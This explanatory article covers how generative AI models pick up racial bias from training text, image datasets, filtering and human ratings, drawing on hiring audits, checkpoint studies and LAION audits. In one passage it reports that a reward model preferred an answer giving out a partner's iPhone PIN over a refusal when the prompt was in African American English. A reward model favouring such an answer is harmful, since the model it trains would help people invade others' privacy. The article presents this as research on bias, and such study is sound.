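# Racial bias that generative AI inherits from human-made training data

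## Training data, racial bias and how each is measured

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text or images on request. A generative model learns from a very large collection of human-made writing, photographs and drawings, and it can pick up racial associations from them along with grammar and composition. Racial bias here means a systematic difference in a model's output linked to race. Researchers look for it when models screen job applications, draw portraits of workers, estimate salaries and give medical advice.

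Language models do not all favour the same racial group. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of job applicants who differed only in name. The one model from 2023 favoured White-associated names. The thirteen later models either showed no clear gap or slightly favoured Black-associated names. Prejudice in old text therefore can't be the whole explanation for how models treat race.

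### From corpus to output

Developers begin with a training corpus, the collection of text or images from which the model learns. A language model's corpus is mostly web pages, books and computer code, while an image model's is usually pictures with captions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a stretch of text, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuation slightly more probable. After a huge number of repetitions, the model reflects which words tend to follow which. The procedure does not distinguish a fair generalisation about a group from a slur that many people repeated.

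After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet very good at following instructions. Developers fix that in post-training, where they train the model further on sample answers, on human preferences between rival answers, or on rewards for answers that meet some test. After release, a user types a prompt (the request), and the model builds its output piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness. That randomness affects measurement. Gao and colleagues switched it off so that each applicant got one fixed decision. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, left it at the default setting to see what ordinary users would get over thousands of requests.

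Human judgement shapes a model before anyone prompts it. The people who publish a lot online don't represent everyone, and outsiders may write more about a group than its own members do. Developers then remove duplicates, spam and pages they consider worthless or offensive. A filter that treats unfamiliar spelling as a sign of low quality would discard text in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. A filter that blocks every page with a racial slur would also discard pages on which Black writers discuss the slur. Raters later compare the model's answers, using company guidelines on what counts as better. Raters who follow those guidelines can teach the model to avoid racist statements and still unintentionally teach it that AAE sounds unprofessional.

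Outsiders can rarely inspect the filters or the ratings, so they infer the rest from prompts and outputs. Van der Linden and colleagues found similar distortions in models from American, Chinese and French companies, and took this as a sign of shared structural causes. Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap changed between successive models from one company, and suggested that post-training had changed it. Both inferences are reasonable and compatible, but neither team observed the training.

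### Three meanings of bias

Researchers don't agree on what a measure of bias should capture. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology that found the papers' motivations vague. Separating three complaints clears up much of the confusion.

One complaint is unequal treatment of identical people. Two applicants have the same record, one has a White-associated name and the other a Black-associated name, and the model advances only one of them. The usual measure is the callback gap:

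callback gap = share of White-associated applications advanced − share of Black-associated applications advanced

The result is in percentage points. Zero means equal average treatment, and a negative number means that the model favours Black-associated names.

Another complaint is that models portray a group in a skewed way, which can happen even when nobody is applying for anything. Suppose a model makes the housekeeper Hispanic nearly every time a user asks for a picture or profile of one. No single result is wrong, since plenty of housekeepers are Hispanic, but the set as a whole is skewed.

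The third kind of bias is worse service for some racial groups. A chatbot might misunderstand questions in AAE more often than the same questions in standard English, or a medical assistant might give Black patients less accurate advice. This harms the person using the system, or the patient whose doctor uses it. A finding about one kind of bias is weak evidence about the other two, because a model that would pass a résumé test can still serve some groups worse, and a model that serves everyone equally well can still draw every surgeon as White.

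### Three standards of comparison

Whether an output is skewed depends on the standard it is compared with, and the three usual standards conflict. The equal-treatment standard requires that the same person get the same answer under a different racial label. The workforce standard requires that the racial mix of the output match that of the people who do the job. The equal-shares standard requires that every group appear equally often.

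In an example with invented numbers, 90% of working accountants are White and 10% are Black. A firm receives 1,000 applications, 800 from White applicants and 200 from Black applicants, and qualifications are distributed the same way in both groups. The firm asks a model for a shortlist of 100.

| Shortlist | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Equal treatment | Workforce match | Equal shares |
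|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 White, 20 Black | 10% | 10% | passes | fails | fails |
| 90 White, 10 Black | 11.25% | 5% | fails | passes | fails |
| 50 White, 50 Black | 6.25% | 25% | fails | fails | passes |

No shortlist can pass all three tests, however good the engineering. The 80–20 list is consistent with equal treatment but does not prove it. Proving it requires swapping the names and checking that the decisions don't change. US employment practice also uses a measure called adverse impact, which compares the selection rates of different groups.

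Equal treatment has the strongest claim to be the standard for decisions about individuals. Gao and colleagues apply it in both directions, so a screener that favours Black-associated names fails just as one that favours White-associated names does. But the standard doesn't cover who got the chance to apply, and it doesn't apply to a portrait of an imaginary accountant.

For portraits and profiles, most researchers use the actual workforce as the standard, because official statistics report its racial makeup. Van der Linden and colleagues asked four models for over 1.5 million worker profiles in 41 occupations and compared the results with US labour statistics for 2023. They treat those statistics as a description of the workforce, not an ideal, because a model that copies the current workforce also copies whatever exclusion shaped it. The official shares can add up to more than 100%, because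 a worker can count under more than one racial category.

Showing racial groups in equal shares avoids copying past imbalances, but it can misinform. Van der Linden and colleagues cite Google's Gemini image generator, which drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers. A company can also use images of a diverse staff to advertise diversity it doesn't have.

Even within the workforce standard, a model can be wrong in two ways. It might show a group too often in every occupation by about the same amount, which is a shift. It might also exaggerate the differences between occupations, so that a group that holds 70% of one job and 30% of another appears at 90% and 10%. Van der Linden and colleagues separate the two by fitting a line that relates each group's share in the generated profiles to its real share across occupations. The height of the line measures the shift, and a slope steeper than one-to-one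 measures the exaggeration. This exaggeration is a form of bias amplification, which means that the skew in the output is larger than the skew in the data or population used for comparison. Amplification does not require hostile intent. If 60% of the people in a job are White and the model always produces the most typical worker, 100% of its workers will be White.

### What human employers do

A racial gap in a model's hiring decisions is hard to judge without comparing it to the gap in human employers' decisions. Economists measure the human gap by sending real employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names that signal race, then counting the replies for each group.

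In the best-known experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago. The callback rates were 9.65% for White-sounding names and 6.45% for Black-sounding names, according to *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), an economics paper that used the result as a quiz question. White-sounding names therefore had a callback rate 3.2 percentage points, or about 50%, higher. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), which reanalysed the data from 1,112 job openings, puts the gap at 3.1 points.

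In a much larger experiment that followed, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), the researchers sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies between 2019 and 2021. They aimed to find 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and send eight applications to each vacancy. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. Employers might have noticed identical résumés, so the researchers varied work histories, schools and layouts at random, and these differences balanced out over thousands of applications. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

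Later papers give different figures for this gap. Keita and colleagues cite 2.1 percentage points, while Gao and colleagues cite 1.6 and describe it as the gap remaining after adjustment for employer and occupation. The original paper, by Kline and colleagues, supports 2.1 as the average gap. The raw difference is 2.0 points, and a regression that adjusts for region, timing and the other traits on the résumé gives 2.05, which they round up to 2.1.

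The article and its appendix contain no employer-and-occupation estimate of 1.6. The figure does turn up there with other meanings:

- It is the gap for one reference type of applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns on his résumé.
- An appendix model of how discrimination varies between companies implies an average company gap of 1.64 points.
- The text gives 1.6 points as one estimate of the spread between companies, which is not a gap between races at all.

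Where Kline and colleagues do separate the effects of company and job title, the mean gap is 1.96 points.

Gao and colleagues report a gap of 2.12 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's 2023 model, and say that it exceeds the human gap. But the correct average gap for employers is about the same as the model's.

The 2.1-point gap is 9% of the contact rate for Black names. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a plain-language summary of the experiment, gives 8.2% because it divides by the rate for White names. Both figures are far below the 50% from 2004, although the gaps in points, 2.1 and 3.2, are fairly close. The large companies replied to nearly three times the share of applicants overall, so a similar gap is a smaller percentage of their contact rate. Comparing a model with a human employer therefore requires each one's overall rate of positive responses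 as well as the gap.

Companies also vary widely around this average. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. They identified 23 companies that they could say with high confidence were discriminating, and six of those were among the eight car dealers and car-service firms in the sample. A model that matches the human average would therefore discriminate more than many employers and much less than some.

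The baseline isn't purely human either, since 83 of the 108 companies took applications through outside hiring platforms, and such platforms often advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues doubt that the software explains much of the racial gap, because the gap varied far less between platforms (a standard deviation of 0.6 points) than between companies (1.9 points). Their experiment also stops at the first contact and covers only entry-level jobs at big firms. Still, other experiments support the general finding. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

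### What different kinds of evidence can show

A paired audit applies the résumé experiment to a model. Researchers submit two applications that are identical except for a racial cue, such as a name, and compare the decisions. Employers might notice duplicate applications, but a model processes separate requests independently, so the rest of the text can match word for word. This makes the comparison cleaner. If the decisions differ systematically, the cue made the difference, but perhaps not through race alone. A name also hints at education, income and citizenship, and Keita and colleagues list other possible influences, such as the wording of the prompt and how many fragments the software splits a name into. The same request can also return different answers on different occasions, so a small gap under a single prompt may not be reliable evidence of racial bias.

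Researchers measure portrayal by counting how often each racial group appears in generated portraits or written profiles. These counts can show that the outputs differ from the racial makeup of the workforce or from equal shares, but not that the model would reject a real applicant. Researchers measure service by comparing the quality of answers across dialects or patient groups. This requires a defensible standard for the right answer, because otherwise they can't tell whether a difference in medical advice is an error or medically justified.

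Some studies start with the training corpus. Researchers count how often two words, or a word and a kind of image, appear together (co-occurrence) and check whether the model's associations match the counts. A close match suggests that the model inherited the association, though post-training may have since altered it, and the match is only a correlation. Interventions, in which researchers change the data, the training or the model's internal state, hold the rest fixed and measure the bias again, give stronger evidence about causes.

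None of these methods measures what happens after a person reads the output. A recruiter may ignore a biased recommendation or follow it without checking it, and researchers can only find out which by studying the people who use the tools.

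## How language models take on racial associations from text

A language model can pick up a racial stereotype while learning to predict words, just as it learns that "pepper" often follows "salt", without anyone deliberately adding it. That makes the stereotype hard to separate from everything else the model has learned.

### Why predicting words rewards stereotypes

Pretraining lowers the average penalty that a model pays for its next-word predictions. For a single prediction, the penalty is:

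penalty = −log₂(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/8 costs three.

Suppose writers use "lazy" more often near the name of one nationality than near others. During training, a model receives a slightly lower average penalty if it raises the probability of "lazy" just after that nationality is mentioned than if its predictions are the same for every nationality, so training pushes it towards the association.

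A large model learns from context as well as from the average associations in its training text. For instance, it can learn that a rebuttal often follows a racist quotation. A short prompt supplies little context, so the average associations have more influence on the output.

### Measuring an association

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

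PMI = log₂ [ P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word)) ]

In a corpus of 1,000,000 sentences, a word for a racial group might appear in 10,000 and a word for a trait in 2,000. By chance, 1% of the trait sentences, or 20, would also contain the group word. If 60 do, that is three times the chance figure, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A PMI of zero means the words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they appear together less often.

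PMI is directly related to the training penalty. The trait word appears in 0.2% of all sentences but in 0.6% of those with the group word. If a model predicting whether the trait word will appear in each of the 10,000 group sentences raises its estimate from 0.2% to 0.6%, its penalty falls by 1.58 bits on each of the 60 sentences that contain the word, or about 95 bits in total. The penalty rises slightly on each of the other 9,940 sentences, by about 58 bits in total. Learning the association therefore lowers the total penalty, even though 99.4% of the sentences about the group don't contain the trait word.

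A high PMI between a word and a racial group doesn't show what people were saying about the group. This problem arises in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, in which Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in pretraining corpora. They used a measure related to PMI, dividing a word's probability in sentences about one racial group by its average probability across groups. The words most associated with "black" included "unarmed", "brutality" and "custody", and those most associated with "white" included "supremacist", "privileged" and "settlers". Much of the list for "black" probably comes from reports of police violence, not from text hostile to Black people.

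Udagawa and colleagues trained a classifier to label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative towards the group it mentions. Sentences about white people were labelled negative most often, over 20% of the time. One example is a report of an assault by three white men who made racist comments. Writers often leave whiteness unmentioned unless race is already the topic, so this result doesn't show that the web is more hostile to white people than to anyone else. The classifier also learned its labels from another language model, which may have biases of its own. The researchers did not train a new model on the text, so their counts describe what a model could learn from it, and other evidence is needed to establish what models do learn.

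### How picking likely words enlarges a skew

A model can produce text that is more skewed than its training data, even if it has learned the data's word probabilities perfectly. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and separate software uses these to pick one. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the software favours the most likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

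Suppose a user asks for a short story about a lawyer, and the model gives one racial description a probability of 60% and another 40%. At a temperature of 1, repeated requests produce a 60/40 split. At 0.5, the software squares both probabilities, giving 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to a split of about 69/31. At zero, it always picks the likelier description, so every lawyer has the same race even though the model's estimate is still 60/40. Temperatures above 1 make the split more even, with a temperature of 2 giving about 55/45.

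Lowering the temperature can enlarge an existing preference but can't create one from an even split. The arithmetic is also simpler than real generation, in which the software makes a new choice at every word fragment. A long profile can hint at race in many places, through a name, a neighbourhood or a school. Still, the example shows why skewed outputs are poor evidence of an equally skewed corpus.

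### When the associations appear

Most studies of bias test finished models, which makes it hard to tell when during training the bias developed. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead tested over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save partway through training. Many came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish checkpoints along with the training data.

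The tests consist of sentence pairs that differ in a word or two, where one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. A pair from StereoSet, one of the two main benchmarks, contrasts an Asian chess player with a Hispanic one. The researchers calculated how probable the model found each sentence, adjusted for length, and counted how often the stereotyped sentence was more probable. A score of 50% nominally means no preference. The other benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs, 508 of which concern race or colour. The scores for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion adjustable numbers (parameters), changed as follows.

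| Point in training | Share of pretraining completed | Stereotype ahead, race pairs | Stereotype ahead, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Step 300 | 0.02% | 42.9% | 43.4% |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| Step 40,000 | 2.1% | 61.6% | 58.4% |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.5% | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 100% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| End of mid-training | – | 60.0% | 59.7% |
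| After post-training | – | 56.3% | 59.7% |

(Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected data, between pretraining and post-training.)

Yahia and colleagues found the sharpest rise in the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. For race, most of the rise came even sooner, with the score passing 61% after about 2% of pretraining. It then varied between 56% and 63% until the end. With only 508 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so this variation probably means little.

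A model that has learned nothing doesn't necessarily score 50%. The untrained model scored 52.6% on race and 21% on religion, probably because of word length and the way the software splits words into fragments. The race score of Pythia's billion-parameter model fell from 43.9% to 26.2% in the first 64 training steps, before the model could predict text to any useful degree, and ended at 54.7%. The rise in a model's score during training is therefore better evidence of what it learned from text than its final score.

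Racial bias rose along with general ability as the small OLMo 2 model was pretrained. Across 40 checkpoints, the model's skill at predicting the last word of a passage had a correlation of 0.79 with its race score on CrowS-Pairs and 0.87 with its score on StereoSet. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the model learns stereotypes from the same word patterns it learns English from. That's plausible, but any two scores that rise early in training and then level off will correlate strongly, so these correlations alone don't show a common source.

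Their check against the corpus is more convincing. For each sentence pair, the researchers counted how often the relevant words occurred within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's training text. They then subtracted the PMI of the anti-stereotyped wording from that of the stereotyped wording. In the invented corpus above, if an opposite trait appears near the group word exactly as often as expected by chance, its PMI is zero and the difference is 1.58 in favour of the stereotype.

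They ranked the pairs once by this difference and once by the model's preference, then correlated the two rankings, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no positive correlation. From training step 2,000, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks for both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and in OLMo 2 it lasted through post-training. Most individual types of bias also showed a positive correlation.

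This is about the best evidence of inheritance that counting words can give, but it is correlational because nobody removed the associated passages and retrained the model. Chance also affects the result. Yahia and colleagues tested ten small Pythia models that shared a corpus and differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. Their race scores on CrowS-Pairs ranged from 45.3% to 52.0% and averaged 48.8%, which indicates no stereotyped preference. On StereoSet, the same models averaged 54.0%. Changing the mix of training data also changed the race scores, sometimes in opposite directions on the two benchmarks.

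### Whether post-training removes them

In the table, the race score falls from 60.0% to 56.3% during post-training, a net change of 19 pairs out of 508. That could be a small improvement, but there is little sign of one in a finer measure, which averages how much more probability the model assigns to the stereotyped sentence. Yahia and colleagues applied this measure to the race pairs in StereoSet before and after post-training, using small versions of three models. It fell by 2.6% for OLMo 2, 4.0% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 1.8% for Meta's Llama 3.2, and all three results are compatible with no change.

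The researchers also tested which parts of a model's internal state contribute to its preference for racial stereotypes. They first ran each sentence normally and recorded the internal state. Then they added random noise to the word for the racial group, so that the model could barely use it. In OLMo 2, this cut the average preference for the stereotype from 0.130 to 0.060 on their log-probability scale. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one piece of the original state at a time. Restoring the group word's state at the first layer recovered 58% of the lost preference.

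The same procedure gave similar results after post-training, with noise reducing the preference from 0.127 to 0.057. The researchers then transplanted states between the two versions of the model. A state from before post-training restored the stereotype in the later version about as well as that version's own state did, and transplanting states from the later version into the earlier one also worked. Post-training seems to have barely changed the mechanism behind the association.

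Yahia and colleagues' evidence is too limited to establish their conclusion that effective remedies have to act during pretraining. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are likely to have, and the transplants used models with 1.5 billion or fewer. Their benchmarks also measure the probability a model assigns to sentences written by others, whereas post-training mostly aims to change how the model answers users. The researchers also tried a question-answering benchmark, but the smaller models favoured particular answer letters whatever the question, which can hide a bias.

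A model could keep an association but stop acting on it in some situations. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, similarly found that models that pass direct tests of social bias can still hold biased associations that indirect tests reveal. The change in direction between older and newer models in Gao and colleagues' hiring test is also easier to explain if decisions can change while associations stay the same. The decisions matter more to somebody who uses a model to screen applicants, but the remaining association is still a risk because an unfamiliar prompt might lead the model to act on it again.

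### What corpora leave out

A model can also learn too little about a group, or learn about it mainly from outsiders. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public pretraining corpora for African American English (AAE), using a classifier that estimates which community's writing a text resembles. AAE's share of documents was highest in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, at 0.18%. It was 0.007% in RedPajama, or about one document in 15,000, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages.

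Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts from one of the corpora, C4. When the classifier put the probability of AAE between 50% and 60%, the readers found features of AAE in 45% of the texts. When it put the probability at 90% or more, they found them in only 23%. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The count might also miss some AAE, such as dialogue inside a document that is mostly in standard English, but this is unlikely to change the general picture.

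Filtering makes the shortage of AAE worse. C4 exists in two versions, with and without a block list that removes pages containing certain offensive words. By Deas and colleagues' count, the list removed about 8% of all documents and 37% of those the classifier labelled as AAE. In the AAE that remained, sentences that drop the verb "to be", such as "he running", were much rarer relative to other features of the dialect. The team also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. Most were more likely to keep standard English than AAE, especially in song lyrics and social media posts.

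Some of the AAE text that survives is hip-hop lyrics, and some comes from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to reproduce and may reinforce stereotypes. That figure is unreliable because their readers hardly agreed on which texts were suitable and agreed no better than chance on which were stereotyped. But a model trained on so little AAE has few ordinary examples to offset the lyrics and imitations.

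### What human ratings add

Post-training can also add a preference for standard English. Developers often can't ask people to rate every answer, so they train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers human raters would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, which also trains it toward any prejudice in the reward model's scores.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 public reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a rule-based program to translate the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE), then checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. For a prompt asking for the PIN of a partner's iPhone,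 the reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English but scored the answer that supplied a PIN higher in AAE.

The researchers also compared the scores for the same answer in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the machine-translated AAE lower, most of them by a wide margin. The results were mixed when people produced the text in both dialects. On 2,365 pairs, each matching AAE from social media or transcribed speech with a standard English version by a human translator, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference.

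Reward models' lower scores for African American English (AAE) may partly reflect awkward writing by the translation program. Linguistics students who speak AAE rated its translations about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The loss of accuracy could have the same cause, since that test used the same translations. But Mire and colleagues trust the results from human-written texts less, because those texts came with no prompt, which is unusual input for a reward model.

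They also found that reward models steer conversations towards standard English even when the user writes in AAE. Whether that is a fault depends on what AAE speakers want from a chatbot. Some might welcome a reply in their own dialect, but others might find it insulting for a machine to imitate them.

### Stereotypes that no text supplied

All of these routes start with something people wrote or rated. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could form a stereotype without any such source. The researchers gave models a hiring game that psychologists had earlier used with human players. The player is a consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four invented peoples, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one applicant from each group applies for a job, and the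 player picks one. The player earns a point for a good hire and nothing for a bad one. The jobs fall into four types, with lawyers and bankers in one and janitors and dishwashers in another.

The models sorted groups of applicants into different jobs, even though every applicant had the same 90% chance of success in every job. A stratification index measured this sorting, and it rises as each group becomes more confined to its own type of work. Random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 hires never divide perfectly evenly. Human players scored 0.84, and leading models averaged 1.39 in the 2025 version of the paper. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the published version covered 15 models and that OpenAI's o3 sorted the applicants most severely.

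The cause appears to be too little experimenting. Suppose the model hires an Aima lawyer in the first round. The hire has a 90% chance of working out, and a success favors choosing another Aima applicant for the next similar job. If the model keeps doing so until someone fails, the run will last ten hires on average. Forty rounds spread over four types of job give only about ten openings each, so one lucky hire can determine which group gets legal work for the whole game, leaving the model without evidence that the other groups would have done just as well.

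If that explanation is right, frequent failure should weaken the pattern, because the model would have to keep trying other groups. When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, GPT-4o's choices came close to random. When they used the model's own estimates of how many people could succeed at each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%, its index rose back to 0.82, or 0.60 if it reasoned before answering. Raising the temperature made little difference. Telling the models to be fair helped only somewhat, but a bonus for hiring from groups not yet tried in that type of job brought nearly all of them below the random baseline.

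Information about individuals also lowered the index. In a version about resettling refugees, which named four real peoples with very small populations, adding each person's age and education lowered it by an average of 0.70. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by only 0.42, so the relevance of the details seems to matter as well as their number.

The models did not inherit these particular stereotypes from their training text. The groups in the hiring game were invented, and different groups came out ahead in different runs, which a fixed association from the corpus could not explain. But the models may well have learned from human text to treat a group label as a clue to ability, and to see a lawyer and a banker as similar kinds of worker.

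The game also depends on memory, since the model saw the results of earlier choices before making each new one. This means the game can't explain the racial gaps that appear when a model judges each résumé separately, but it does apply to a hiring agent that keeps track of which past recruits did well. Wu and colleagues found that newer and more capable models stratified more in the game, even as they improved on standard bias tests made up of separate questions. An employer who relied on those tests could pick the model most likely to develop new prejudices while hiring.

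## How image datasets shape the people that image models draw

The best-documented collections of captioned pictures for training image models come from LAION, a non-profit founded in 2021. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes how LAION gathered image links from web pages archived by Common Crawl, along with each image's alt text, the short description that web authors add for people who can't see it. LAION-5B, the largest collection, has 5.86 billion image-text pairs. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on a filtered part of it.

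### Learning a default appearance

To train a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise from each noisy picture and its caption. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. If most training pictures captioned "a doctor" show light-skinned people, the model makes smaller errors by predicting light skin when noise hides the face. It therefore learns a default appearance for doctors even if no caption mentions race.

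Captions that mention race only for some people can strengthen an image model's tendency to draw White people by default. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of doctors, 800 White and 200 Black. If every caption is "a doctor", 80% of the pictures with that caption show a White person. If half of the pictures of Black doctors are instead captioned "a Black doctor", the pictures still captioned "a doctor" show 800 White doctors and 100 Black ones, and the White share rises to 89%.

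In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) examined captions that human annotators wrote for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The annotators mentioned race for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared White. In about a quarter of the cases where they called someone White, they were also describing a person of another race.

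That is an 18-fold difference, but both rates are very low. At COCO's rates, only about one of the 200 Black doctors would have a racial label, which would barely change the default. The mix of people in the pictures matters far more. Light-skinned people were 7.5 times as common in COCO as dark-skinned people. Web authors may mention race more often than COCO's annotators did.

A similar default appears in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts. The 2024 paper *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* tested whether CLIP matched a face more closely with "a photo of a person" or with a caption that also named the person's race. It found that the plain caption was the closer match for 51% and 54% of White faces in two datasets and 33% in a third, while Black and Asian faces matched the caption with the race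 more closely. CLIP therefore comes closest to treating White as the default race, though not very consistently.

Replacing alt text with machine-written captions might not reduce racial bias. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that models often used words such as "African-American" in text about pictures of Black people, but didn't use "white" or "Caucasian" for White people.

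### Who appears in LAION, and beside which words

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) were the first to count the people in a whole corpus of this kind by race, in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They studied an earlier LAION collection of 400 million image-caption pairs. Detection software found about 200 million people who appeared large enough to label, in 108 million images. The researchers trained a classifier to assign each person to one of seven racial or ethnic groups or to "unclear". For its training examples, they searched for captions containing country names and ethnic terms, and kept a person only when three AI models all chose the group that the caption suggested.

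The classifier labelled about 28% of the people White, roughly four times the share it labelled Black, the next largest group. It labelled more than half "unclear", so people labelled White made up over 56% of those given a racial label.

Girrbach and colleagues also collected every image whose alt text contained one of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist" or "suspect". They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset:

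relative change = (share of crime-captioned images ÷ share of all images) − 1

Among images with a clear racial label, the researchers found that the share showing Black people was 51% higher in images with crime words than in all images. For Middle Eastern people, it was 206% higher. To illustrate with invented starting shares, if Black people appeared in 10% of all these images, one would expect them in 100 of 1,000 images with crime words, and a 51% increase would bring that to 151. If Middle Eastern people appeared in 5%, a 206% increase would raise the expected 50 images to 153.

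By the same figures, pictures of Black people have a crime word in the caption about 1.9 times as often as pictures of White people (1.51 ÷ 0.78).

| Perceived group | Relative change with crime words | Rate of crime captions compared with White people |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.9 times |
| Black | +51% | 1.9 times |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.5 times |
| Latino | +19% | 1.5 times |
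| South Asian | +13% | 1.4 times |
| White | −22% | – |
| East Asian | −22% | the same |

White people can still be the largest group in the crime-captioned images, because they make up a much larger share of all images. In the invented example, if that share were 60%, they would appear in 468 of the 1,000. Alt text describes a whole image, so the crime word may also refer to somebody other than the person labelled, who could be a victim, a police officer or an actor. News reports about police violence probably account for some of the association, as they do for words such as "custody" in the Common Crawl text that Udagawa and colleagues studied. But a model that learns which faces appear beside "suspect" cannot reliably separate those cases.

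Captions of pictures showing Middle Eastern people were also the most likely to be negative, at 40% of those that weren't neutral in tone. The researchers also had another model describe each person and looked for themes typical of each group. They found weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, basketball and assault for Black men, and ageing and ice hockey for White men. The themes for Black women included volcanic eruptions, which the researchers couldn't explain. These themes are weaker evidence about the web, because the model that wrote the descriptions could have added its own stereotypes.

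A second audit, *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026), randomly sampled about a million image links from the larger LAION-5B, half from its English part and half from its multilingual part. Fewer than half of the links still worked, and the retrieved images contained 79,902 usable faces. Two labelling tools, FairFace and DeepFace, each labelled 50–60% of the faces as White, close to the share among labelled people in LAION-400M. The multilingual part was only slightly more diverse than the English part.

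Among the smaller groups, FairFace classified more faces as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did. In both tools' results, Black, Indian and Latino people each made up less than one-sixth of the faces, the share each of the six groups would have if all were equal. Comparing the groups with equal shares doesn't show whether the dataset matches the world's population or the people who use the web.

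Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also checked whether some races appeared more often with angry or sad faces. The links were weak and depended on the labelling tool. The crime-word finding came from an audit of captions, so the two results are compatible. Together, they suggest that the negative associations come more from what people write beside pictures than from the expressions in them.

Developers often filter LAION with an aesthetics predictor, software that scores how attractive an image is, so neither audit describes exactly which images a particular model was trained on. Taylor and colleagues examined the captions of images that scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off. Images were more likely to pass if their captions mentioned Asian or African people than if they mentioned Latino, Caucasian or European people. The predictor may give higher scores to pictures of Asian and African people,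 but the difference could also reflect how rarely captions identify White people as White. Only 26 of the images that passed had "Latino" or a variant of it in their captions.

### How reliable the racial labels are

All these counts depend on software guessing race from appearance, and people don't agree on the right answer. When two people labelled 648 of the LAION-400M images for Girrbach and colleagues, their agreement was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky matches:

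kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If all eight labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and a kappa of 0.654 would mean that the two people agreed on about 70% of the images. The classifier's agreement with them was almost as high, at 0.638. So the classifier copies human judgement fairly well, but that judgement is itself uncertain. Perceived race can also differ from how people identify themselves, and none of the audits could check for this.

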